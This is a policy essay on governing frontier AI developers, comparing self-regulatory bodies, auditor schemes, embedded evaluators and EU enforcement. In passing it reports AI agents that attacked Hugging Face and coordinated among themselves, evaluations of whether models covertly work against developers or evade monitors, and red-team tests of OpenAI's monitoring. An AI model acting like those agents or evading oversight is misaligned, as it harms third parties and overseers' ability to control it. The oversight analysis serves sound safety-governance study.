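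OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the more specific claims come from a report nine days later in The Information, a technology news site, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plan. Stan (2026) relayed that report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but could not verify it. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

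The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, adds that the Authority would turn the developers' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards of practice. The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, as the Commerce Department's institute does now. The companies had also reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming its chief executive.

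The companies had first wanted federal oversight. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. But according to Stan, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies proceeded without the government. In late September, the Authority was still only a plan, and nobody had explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

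The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If the Authority opens in early 2027, the companies will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an interest in the matter, as do the three companies designing the Authority. A testing standard that costs $50 million to meet would be a minor expense for Google but might keep a smaller company out of the market.

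### What makes FINRA a regulator

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938. The act allowed brokers to form associations that regulate their own members, provided the associations registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets.

Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. Its staff inspect members' records, and anyone who refuses to answer their questions can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel firms. In 2021 it fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers more than $12 million. Robinhood could not have escaped by resigning its membership, because it would then have had to stop dealing with the public.

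The SEC supervises all this. It reviews FINRA's rules and can change them, inspects FINRA's work, and hears appeals from people and firms that FINRA has punished. They can then go to a federal court. American courts take this supervision seriously. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that can put a company out of business has something like government power, and the court wanted the government to keep control of that power.

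The three AI companies could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook, but its powers come from Congress. A purely private Authority would lack most of them:

| Feature | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute, and registration with the SEC | A contract among its members |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages that deal with the public | Optional, so a developer can stay out or leave |
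| Access to information | Members must produce records and answer questions | Whatever members agree to show |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans from the industry | Penalties that members accept in advance, or expulsion |
| Public supervision | The SEC reviews rules and hears appeals | None |

Contracts can achieve more than the table might suggest. Football clubs, for example, agree to pay fines their leagues impose. But a club that leaves its league has nobody to play against, whereas a developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. Expulsion would be a serious penalty only if customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with companies outside the Authority.

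### The nuclear operators' example

The American nuclear industry created that kind of pressure. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch how people work there, including engineers from other operators who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO then grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but has traditionally revealed them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a poorly run plant must face the others.

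A bad grade also costs an operator money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator, backs up both INPO and the insurer, and can fine an operator or shut its plant.

Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why operators accepted this. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each operator had a stake in how the others ran their plants. But Rees also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's leadership a scathing assessment of the company, and the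 top executives soon left. INPO knew more than the NRC about how the plant was run, but its criticism had much more effect after the NRC shut the plant down.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face brought scrutiny to the whole industry, including companies whose agents were not involved. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would be a form of peer review.

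However, American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so one lost little by showing another how it ran its plant. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things very valuable to OpenAI. The Authority could send its own staff instead, but it would then lack some of the expertise that INPO gets from reviewers who work at other plants. It would also have no equivalent of the NRC behind it, so nobody outside the industry could step in when a company ignored a bad grade. That would make it harder to defend keeping grades confidential.

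### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and dealing openly with neighbours. The association required its members to take part from 1989, but in its early years the programme had no compulsory outside checks and no real penalties for ignoring the codes.

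In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. This let them track how clean plants were for their type over time, at companies inside and outside the programme.

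Companies that were dirtier than their peers, and so had the most to improve, were more likely to take part. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up their improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that without sanctions, a company can benefit from the programme's good name while leaving the expensive work to others.

Companies in the study were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data do not show. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a different method to deal with this problem and still found that plants whose owners took part polluted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. Emissions are only part of what Responsible Care covered, and neither result is much evidence about the outside certification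 that the trade association began to require in the 2000s.

Based on what is known about it, the planned Authority falls somewhere between INPO and the early Responsible Care. Certified auditors would be an improvement on members judging themselves. But the Authority has no known penalties, and AI companies, unlike chemical companies, would have no legal duty to report the harm in question to a public database. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care members were falling behind because they had comparable figures that the government had collected from members and non-members, but nobody could do the same study of frontier AI today.

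### Antitrust limits

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. An agreement on how to test models is usually easier to defend than one to release fewer models or train them more slowly, which can look like a cartel limiting supply. Dario Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like an attempt to keep competitors out.

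Ferguson's and Amodei's concerns are both legitimate, and public supervision is one way to address them. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that the New York Stock Exchange had fixed for its members, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI body with a public supervisor might get similar protection if Congress provided for it. The three companies would take a greater legal risk by going ahead without a public supervisor, especially if the Authority tried to slow the industry down, as Hassabis had suggested.

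### Competing private regulators

A single industry body is not the only way to use private expertise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes several private bodies that would compete for developers' business under a government licence. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to set standards and check compliance. Applicants have to show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
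2. A developer can choose one of these bodies and ask it for a certificate. The body audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, which means that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue it for damages.
4. A developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its private regulator withdraws the certificate.
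5. The commission regularly reviews the private regulators and can revoke the licence of any that have been negligent, such as by ignoring violations.

Ball thinks that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that its rules would tend to become more complicated and costly. Private regulators would have a reason to look for cheaper and better methods, including using AI to monitor AI. They could also specialise, with one writing standards for open models and another for robotics.

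He regards lawsuits as a poor alternative because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, one unusual case at a time. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay for frauds that customers commit by phone. The comparison is less convincing if a developer can recognise and refuse dangerous requests at a reasonable cost. The safe harbour would weaken the developer's incentive to do so, and victims would bear the loss if the private regulator's standards were too low.

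The safe harbour would also not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only misuse by other people. Ball thinks a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people. So the reward for joining has little to do with the kind of accident that became the industry's main worry in 2026, though a private regulator could still cover such accidents in its standards.

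Ball drew heavily on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, too, the government licenses competing private regulators and companies can switch between them, but companies must have one. The government also decides what results the private regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and leaves them to work out how. Ball would let a developer stay outside the system and accept the risk of lawsuits, and would let legislators add targets later, when they had more data.

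### Shopping for the mildest overseer

The obvious worry about both schemes is that developers will choose the least demanding private regulator. Finance offers a bad precedent. Before the 2008 crisis, banks selling mortgage-backed securities could choose among a few SEC-recognised rating agencies, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Ball proposes making a lax regulator's clients share the consequences. If the commission revoked a private regulator's licence, every developer that regulator had certified would lose the safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a regulator known for accepting careless clients.

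A made-up example shows when this would work. Suppose a lax regulator saves a developer $20 million a year compared with a strict one, and losing the safe harbour would cost the developer $400 million. Choosing the lax regulator then saves money on average unless it raises the yearly chance of losing the safe harbour by more than five percentage points. An increase that large is unlikely if the commission rarely investigates or revokes licences only after disasters.

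The threat of revoking a regulator's licence also becomes less believable as more developers choose that regulator. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so if four of them used one private regulator, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits. A commission that cared about the economy might look for a reason not to do it. Giving the developers a few months to find a new regulator would make revocation easier to carry out but less frightening. If every developer had a different regulator, each regulator would depend on one client for its income and could hardly afford to lose it.

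Making membership compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would stop the least careful developer from avoiding oversight, but not from choosing the mildest regulator available. Their main protection against lax regulators is that a regulator would lose its licence if its clients kept missing the government's target. This could work well for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud or small data leaks, but would work badly for catastrophes. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year under a lax regulator and a 0.1% chance under a strict one, both regulators will probably have a perfect record after ten years.

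For these rare harms, the government would have to inspect how the private regulators work. It could plant a known fault in a model and see whose testers find it. It could also publish a minimum standard for private regulators. Both would need officials who understand the subject well, so competition among private regulators would reduce the government's need for expertise by less than it first appears.

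### What California enacted

California came closest to trying Ball's idea, with a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the bill would originally have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but neither the presumption nor the commission survived.

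Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) tasks an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, with designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An IVO is an AI auditor that has shown the agency it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them.

The agency must publish the application requirements and the criteria for choosing IVOs, taking existing standards into account. It must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge a developer the market rate but cannot accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. It must also convene working groups that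 include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require it to publish what it found at any particular developer.

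SB 813 also doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Developers who volunteer for an audit get only a small legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* takes this to mean a court might count the audit in the company's favour.

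California therefore got state-approved auditors instead of the private regulators Ball proposed. Fewer developers may take part because the reward is weaker, but developers also have less reason to shop for a lenient IVO. Under Ball's scheme, a lenient regulator's certificate would block a misuse claim until someone withdrew the certificate or proved serious misconduct, whereas SB 813 lets the victim's lawyers tell the court that the audit was superficial.

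A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who can be an auditor. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can audit the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

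SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, and originally gave the agency until the start of 2028 to finish the IVO criteria. Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom ordered the agency to finish them by 1 May 2027. He also moved the opening of the auditor register up to 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline for opening it.

On 18 November Newsom released much more demanding recommendations from an expert group that included Hadfield. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. That would bring California closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan than to Ball's, because developers could no longer opt out and state standards would limit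 how lenient an auditor could be. But SB 813 expressly leaves audits optional, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to require them.

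## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they check?

California will soon have a list of approved AI auditors, and the companies that signed the White House Accord have each agreed to hire an auditor. In both cases the developer picks and pays the auditor. This gives the developer a lot of influence over things the auditor needs, though the auditor can still do honest work.

An outside evaluator needs access to models, records and the staff who know where the problems are, because without it the evaluator can test only what any customer can. It also needs enough skill to notice when an answer is incomplete. It must be free to publish an unfavourable report without losing its funding, since an evaluator with no right to publish is in effect a consultant. Someone must also have a duty to act on what the evaluator finds.

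### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face attack

METR's August 2026 investigation at OpenAI is the best public example of an outside review after an accident. OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days at the end of July. It invited them back in early August to answer their questions about how it had compiled the data it gave them, and again in mid-August to give them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had pointed out gaps.

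During the last visit, METR corrected its misreading of PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages. METR had taken it for a stage in one of their joint projects, but it was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that had organised hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public might have read a report that misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

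More time would not have solved every problem. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The evaluators' own tools therefore partly limited the investigation, and a stricter law would not have improved those tools.

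Money was less of a problem. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In August it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could annoy a developer without running short of money. Losing access would be harder to withstand. The researchers admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, though they stood by its conclusions.

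OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes a redaction. These terms were still better than those in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing anything.

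The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so METR could not say whether they would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine both that question and whether particular training runs taught the agents to misbehave. METR estimates that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### OpenAI's four agreements

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes parts of the announcement at length.

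| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems; approved staff | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train | Internal models and systems, studied with Goodfire's own tools | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
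| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, transcripts and monitoring records | METR sets priorities within the run; OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

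Apollo has the most ambitious assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that models do not do this under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four held up, OpenAI would have a fairly strong argument that its models were not plotting against it. A failed claim would show OpenAI which part of its safety work to fix.

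METR can decide what to look for within the single training run it examines. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope. In October METR reported on a similar exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

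Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second one in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, on how test results influence decisions to release a model. The second assessment may matter more to the public, because good tests have little effect if managers can ignore the results.

Goodfire is in a different position from the other three. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. The work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as an outside check.

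### How much can OpenAI keep from them?

Critics doubt that these agreements give evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation argued that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, so they have a grievance, but they also know where an evaluator would need to look.

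Apollo's terms let OpenAI keep control without a veto. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

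If an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because the engineer might be wrong, but it gives the company under examination a say in whether the evidence counts. Apollo's main protection is that it may announce when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, and repeated refusals would make OpenAI look bad.

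OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The first point is true, and it would be unfair to treat a pilot as the final system. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams and has given each organisation different terms. Different terms make sense for different jobs, but it is harder to justify OpenAI approving individual evaluators, beyond checking for security risks or conflicts of interest.

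The most important omission, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could conclude that a model is probably not plotting anything, and METR could find no new misbehaviour in the training run, without either learning whether OpenAI had run the monitors it promised to run. The failure to run monitors was a large part of what went wrong in July. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the agreements support its promise in the Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. The agreements support that promise for only some of the controls.

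OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported this in September as one of seven principles. Security researchers usually give software companies time to fix a flaw, because publishing it earlier helps attackers. That reasoning doesn't apply to a finding that managers broke their own rules, because nobody outside could exploit it.

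### What Anthropic has given METR

Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. In October it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's approach to sharing information is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's approved list. It encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

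Anthropic gave up any right to block METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. However, a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, while METR had this access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

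Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

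Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that as recently as 5 October, days before the final terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Dario Amodei had written in September that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and the final terms kept that promise, at least for METR. An open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, which called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, may have helped secure those terms.

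An evaluator can be free to publish its conclusions without readers being able to check them. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so readers had to decide how much to trust METR, though this was better than having to trust Anthropic.

### The Gujarat experiment

Factory pollution audits provide unusually good evidence on what happens when companies choose their own auditors, though factories are much easier to measure than AI models. The Indian state of Gujarat has long required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution over several visits and reports the results to the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant chose its auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

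The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. They reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
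2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish its auditor.
3. Other engineers revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again, and auditors knew that this might happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates, such as soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference.

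Measurements at the end of the experiment showed that plants under the new system were also emitting less pollution than the others. The average difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, a real but modest improvement compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

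All 233 plants got the whole package of changes, so the experiment can't measure precisely how much each one contributed. But it shows that the old auditors were usually capable of measuring pollution and that many had good commercial reasons to report it inaccurately.

### Would the same rules work for AI?

Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy, because OpenAI and Anthropic have together named only six outside organisations in these programmes, and the six do different work. A lottery could waste their expertise by assigning Goodfire to study biological weapons, for example, or SecureBio to study the inside of a model. Conflicts of interest would narrow the choice further. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule had applied strictly to whole organisations, METR would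 have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Who chooses the evaluator matters more than whether the choice is random. A public body could choose an evaluator with the right skills from a short list, ask about conflicts of interest, and rotate the job every couple of years when it had enough candidates. The developer could object to someone with a clear conflict but could not choose a replacement. This would remove much of the evaluator's incentive to please the developer without requiring a large market of evaluators.

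Central payment would be easier. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays evaluators at a set rate. This might help Apollo or Faculty a good deal, but it would help METR less, because METR already refuses payment for this work and still depends on developers for access. METR would benefit more from a right of access that didn't depend on what it wrote in its last report. Gujarat's auditors had an advantage here, because the law already required the plants to have an audit.

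Repeat checks also suit a small market, since a second team needs to redo only a sample of the work. Developers would have to keep the relevant model versions and logs and give the second team the same access as the first. The results would be less clear than in Gujarat, where two engineers measuring soot from the same chimney should get similar numbers. Two capable teams can disagree about whether the same AI model was being deceptive or was merely confused. A second team could still find out whether the first had read the transcripts it claimed to, or had missed something obvious. Government testers could do some of this work.

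Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky. Nobody can reliably and independently measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so a bonus for agreeing with a second team might encourage both teams to report whatever they expected the other to find. An evaluator who correctly reported an alarming result that others disputed could lose money. For now, it would be safer to pay a fixed fee and drop evaluators who do careless work.

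None of these changes would create a regulator able to act on the evaluators' reports. The Gujarat plants cleaned up because a regulator could act on what the auditors found. If Apollo or METR reports that an OpenAI model is dangerous, OpenAI's directors can still ignore the report.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

A regulator with strong powers can still fail if it relies too heavily on the companies it oversees for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks. Since 2009 Boeing has had authority to manage a group of its own staff who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a design meet FAA rules. Boeing pays their salaries. The arrangement has advantages, because the FAA could hardly employ specialists in every component of every aircraft, and American airlines had an excellent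 safety record under it.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed its weaknesses. Boeing had added a flight control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The system relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

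Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who most needed to know about the change did not. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The officials they deceived were responsible for training requirements, so pilots' manuals and training materials left MCAS out. Delegation was not the only cause, since a company can also deceive a regulator that does every check itself. But delegation left fewer people at the FAA who knew the design well enough to notice what Boeing had not told them.

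A 2020 congressional report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. These employees could see problems that the FAA could not, but their careers depended on the company they might have to contradict.

Embedded AI evaluators are better placed than Boeing's delegates because they work for their own organisations, not for the AI company. The internal checking teams that the Accord requires are more like Boeing's delegates, since they will have the same divided loyalties, but they will have no equivalent of the FAA to report to. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it gave the FAA a role in approving the people Boeing selects and protected their right to speak to the agency directly. Apollo's rule on unapproved employees does the opposite, because it involves the company in a conversation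 that an employee may have wanted to keep from it.

### Registers and compulsory audits

California and Illinois have each supplied a different part of a more independent system. California's AB 1405 identifies auditors through a public register. An earlier version of the bill also required the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a way for people to report misconduct by registered auditors. Such reporting is valuable in a young profession because it would make it harder for an auditor with a bad record in one place to start afresh in another. The state could also assign auditors from the register.

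However, a register doesn't itself create demand for audits. AB 1405 applies when another law already calls for an audit, so voluntary assessments like Apollo's at OpenAI would not appear to need a registered auditor. Enrolling also doesn't show that an auditor is good. SB 813's approval process is meant to show that, but audits under that law are optional.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires the large frontier developers it covers to be audited every year. This removes a developer's option of not inviting anyone after a bad year, which goodwill from Anthropic or OpenAI cannot do. A yearly audit is also well suited to checking whether a company did what its own safety framework says, which OpenAI's four agreements don't cover. An auditor can check months of records to see whether the monitors were running, who approved each exception and what happened after each alert.

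Annual auditing is less suited to catching an accident as it happens. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days, and a developer can train a new model and use it internally between two audits. Embedded evaluators could cover more of the time between audits, if developers let them stay.

Making an audit compulsory also doesn't make the auditor independent. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and under the old system they missed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. If a developer can choose its auditor each year and negotiate the fee, an auditor hoping to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient. A state could fix much of this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer.

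## How can a voluntary promise be made enforceable?

A compulsory audit can show that a developer broke a promise, but someone still needs the power to penalise the developer or make it fix the problem. The promises that companies made to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026 gave nobody this power. That power can come from a law that gives a voluntary code legal effect, a law that makes companies publish safety policies and follow them, older laws against deception and harm, or a private contract.

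### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most capable models. For example, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and civil society, is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. They also promise to write a safety framework, send it to the AI Office and, in most cases, have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models.

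Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them. Meta refused to sign in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to both. The European Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

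A signatory that breaks the Code doesn't automatically break the Act. If it reported a breach after eight days, it could argue that this was not an undue delay, but it would struggle because it had already accepted that five days was enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer that ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. If a developer under scrutiny offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally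 binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq). Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after the AI Office found that the documents they had voluntarily provided were insufficient.

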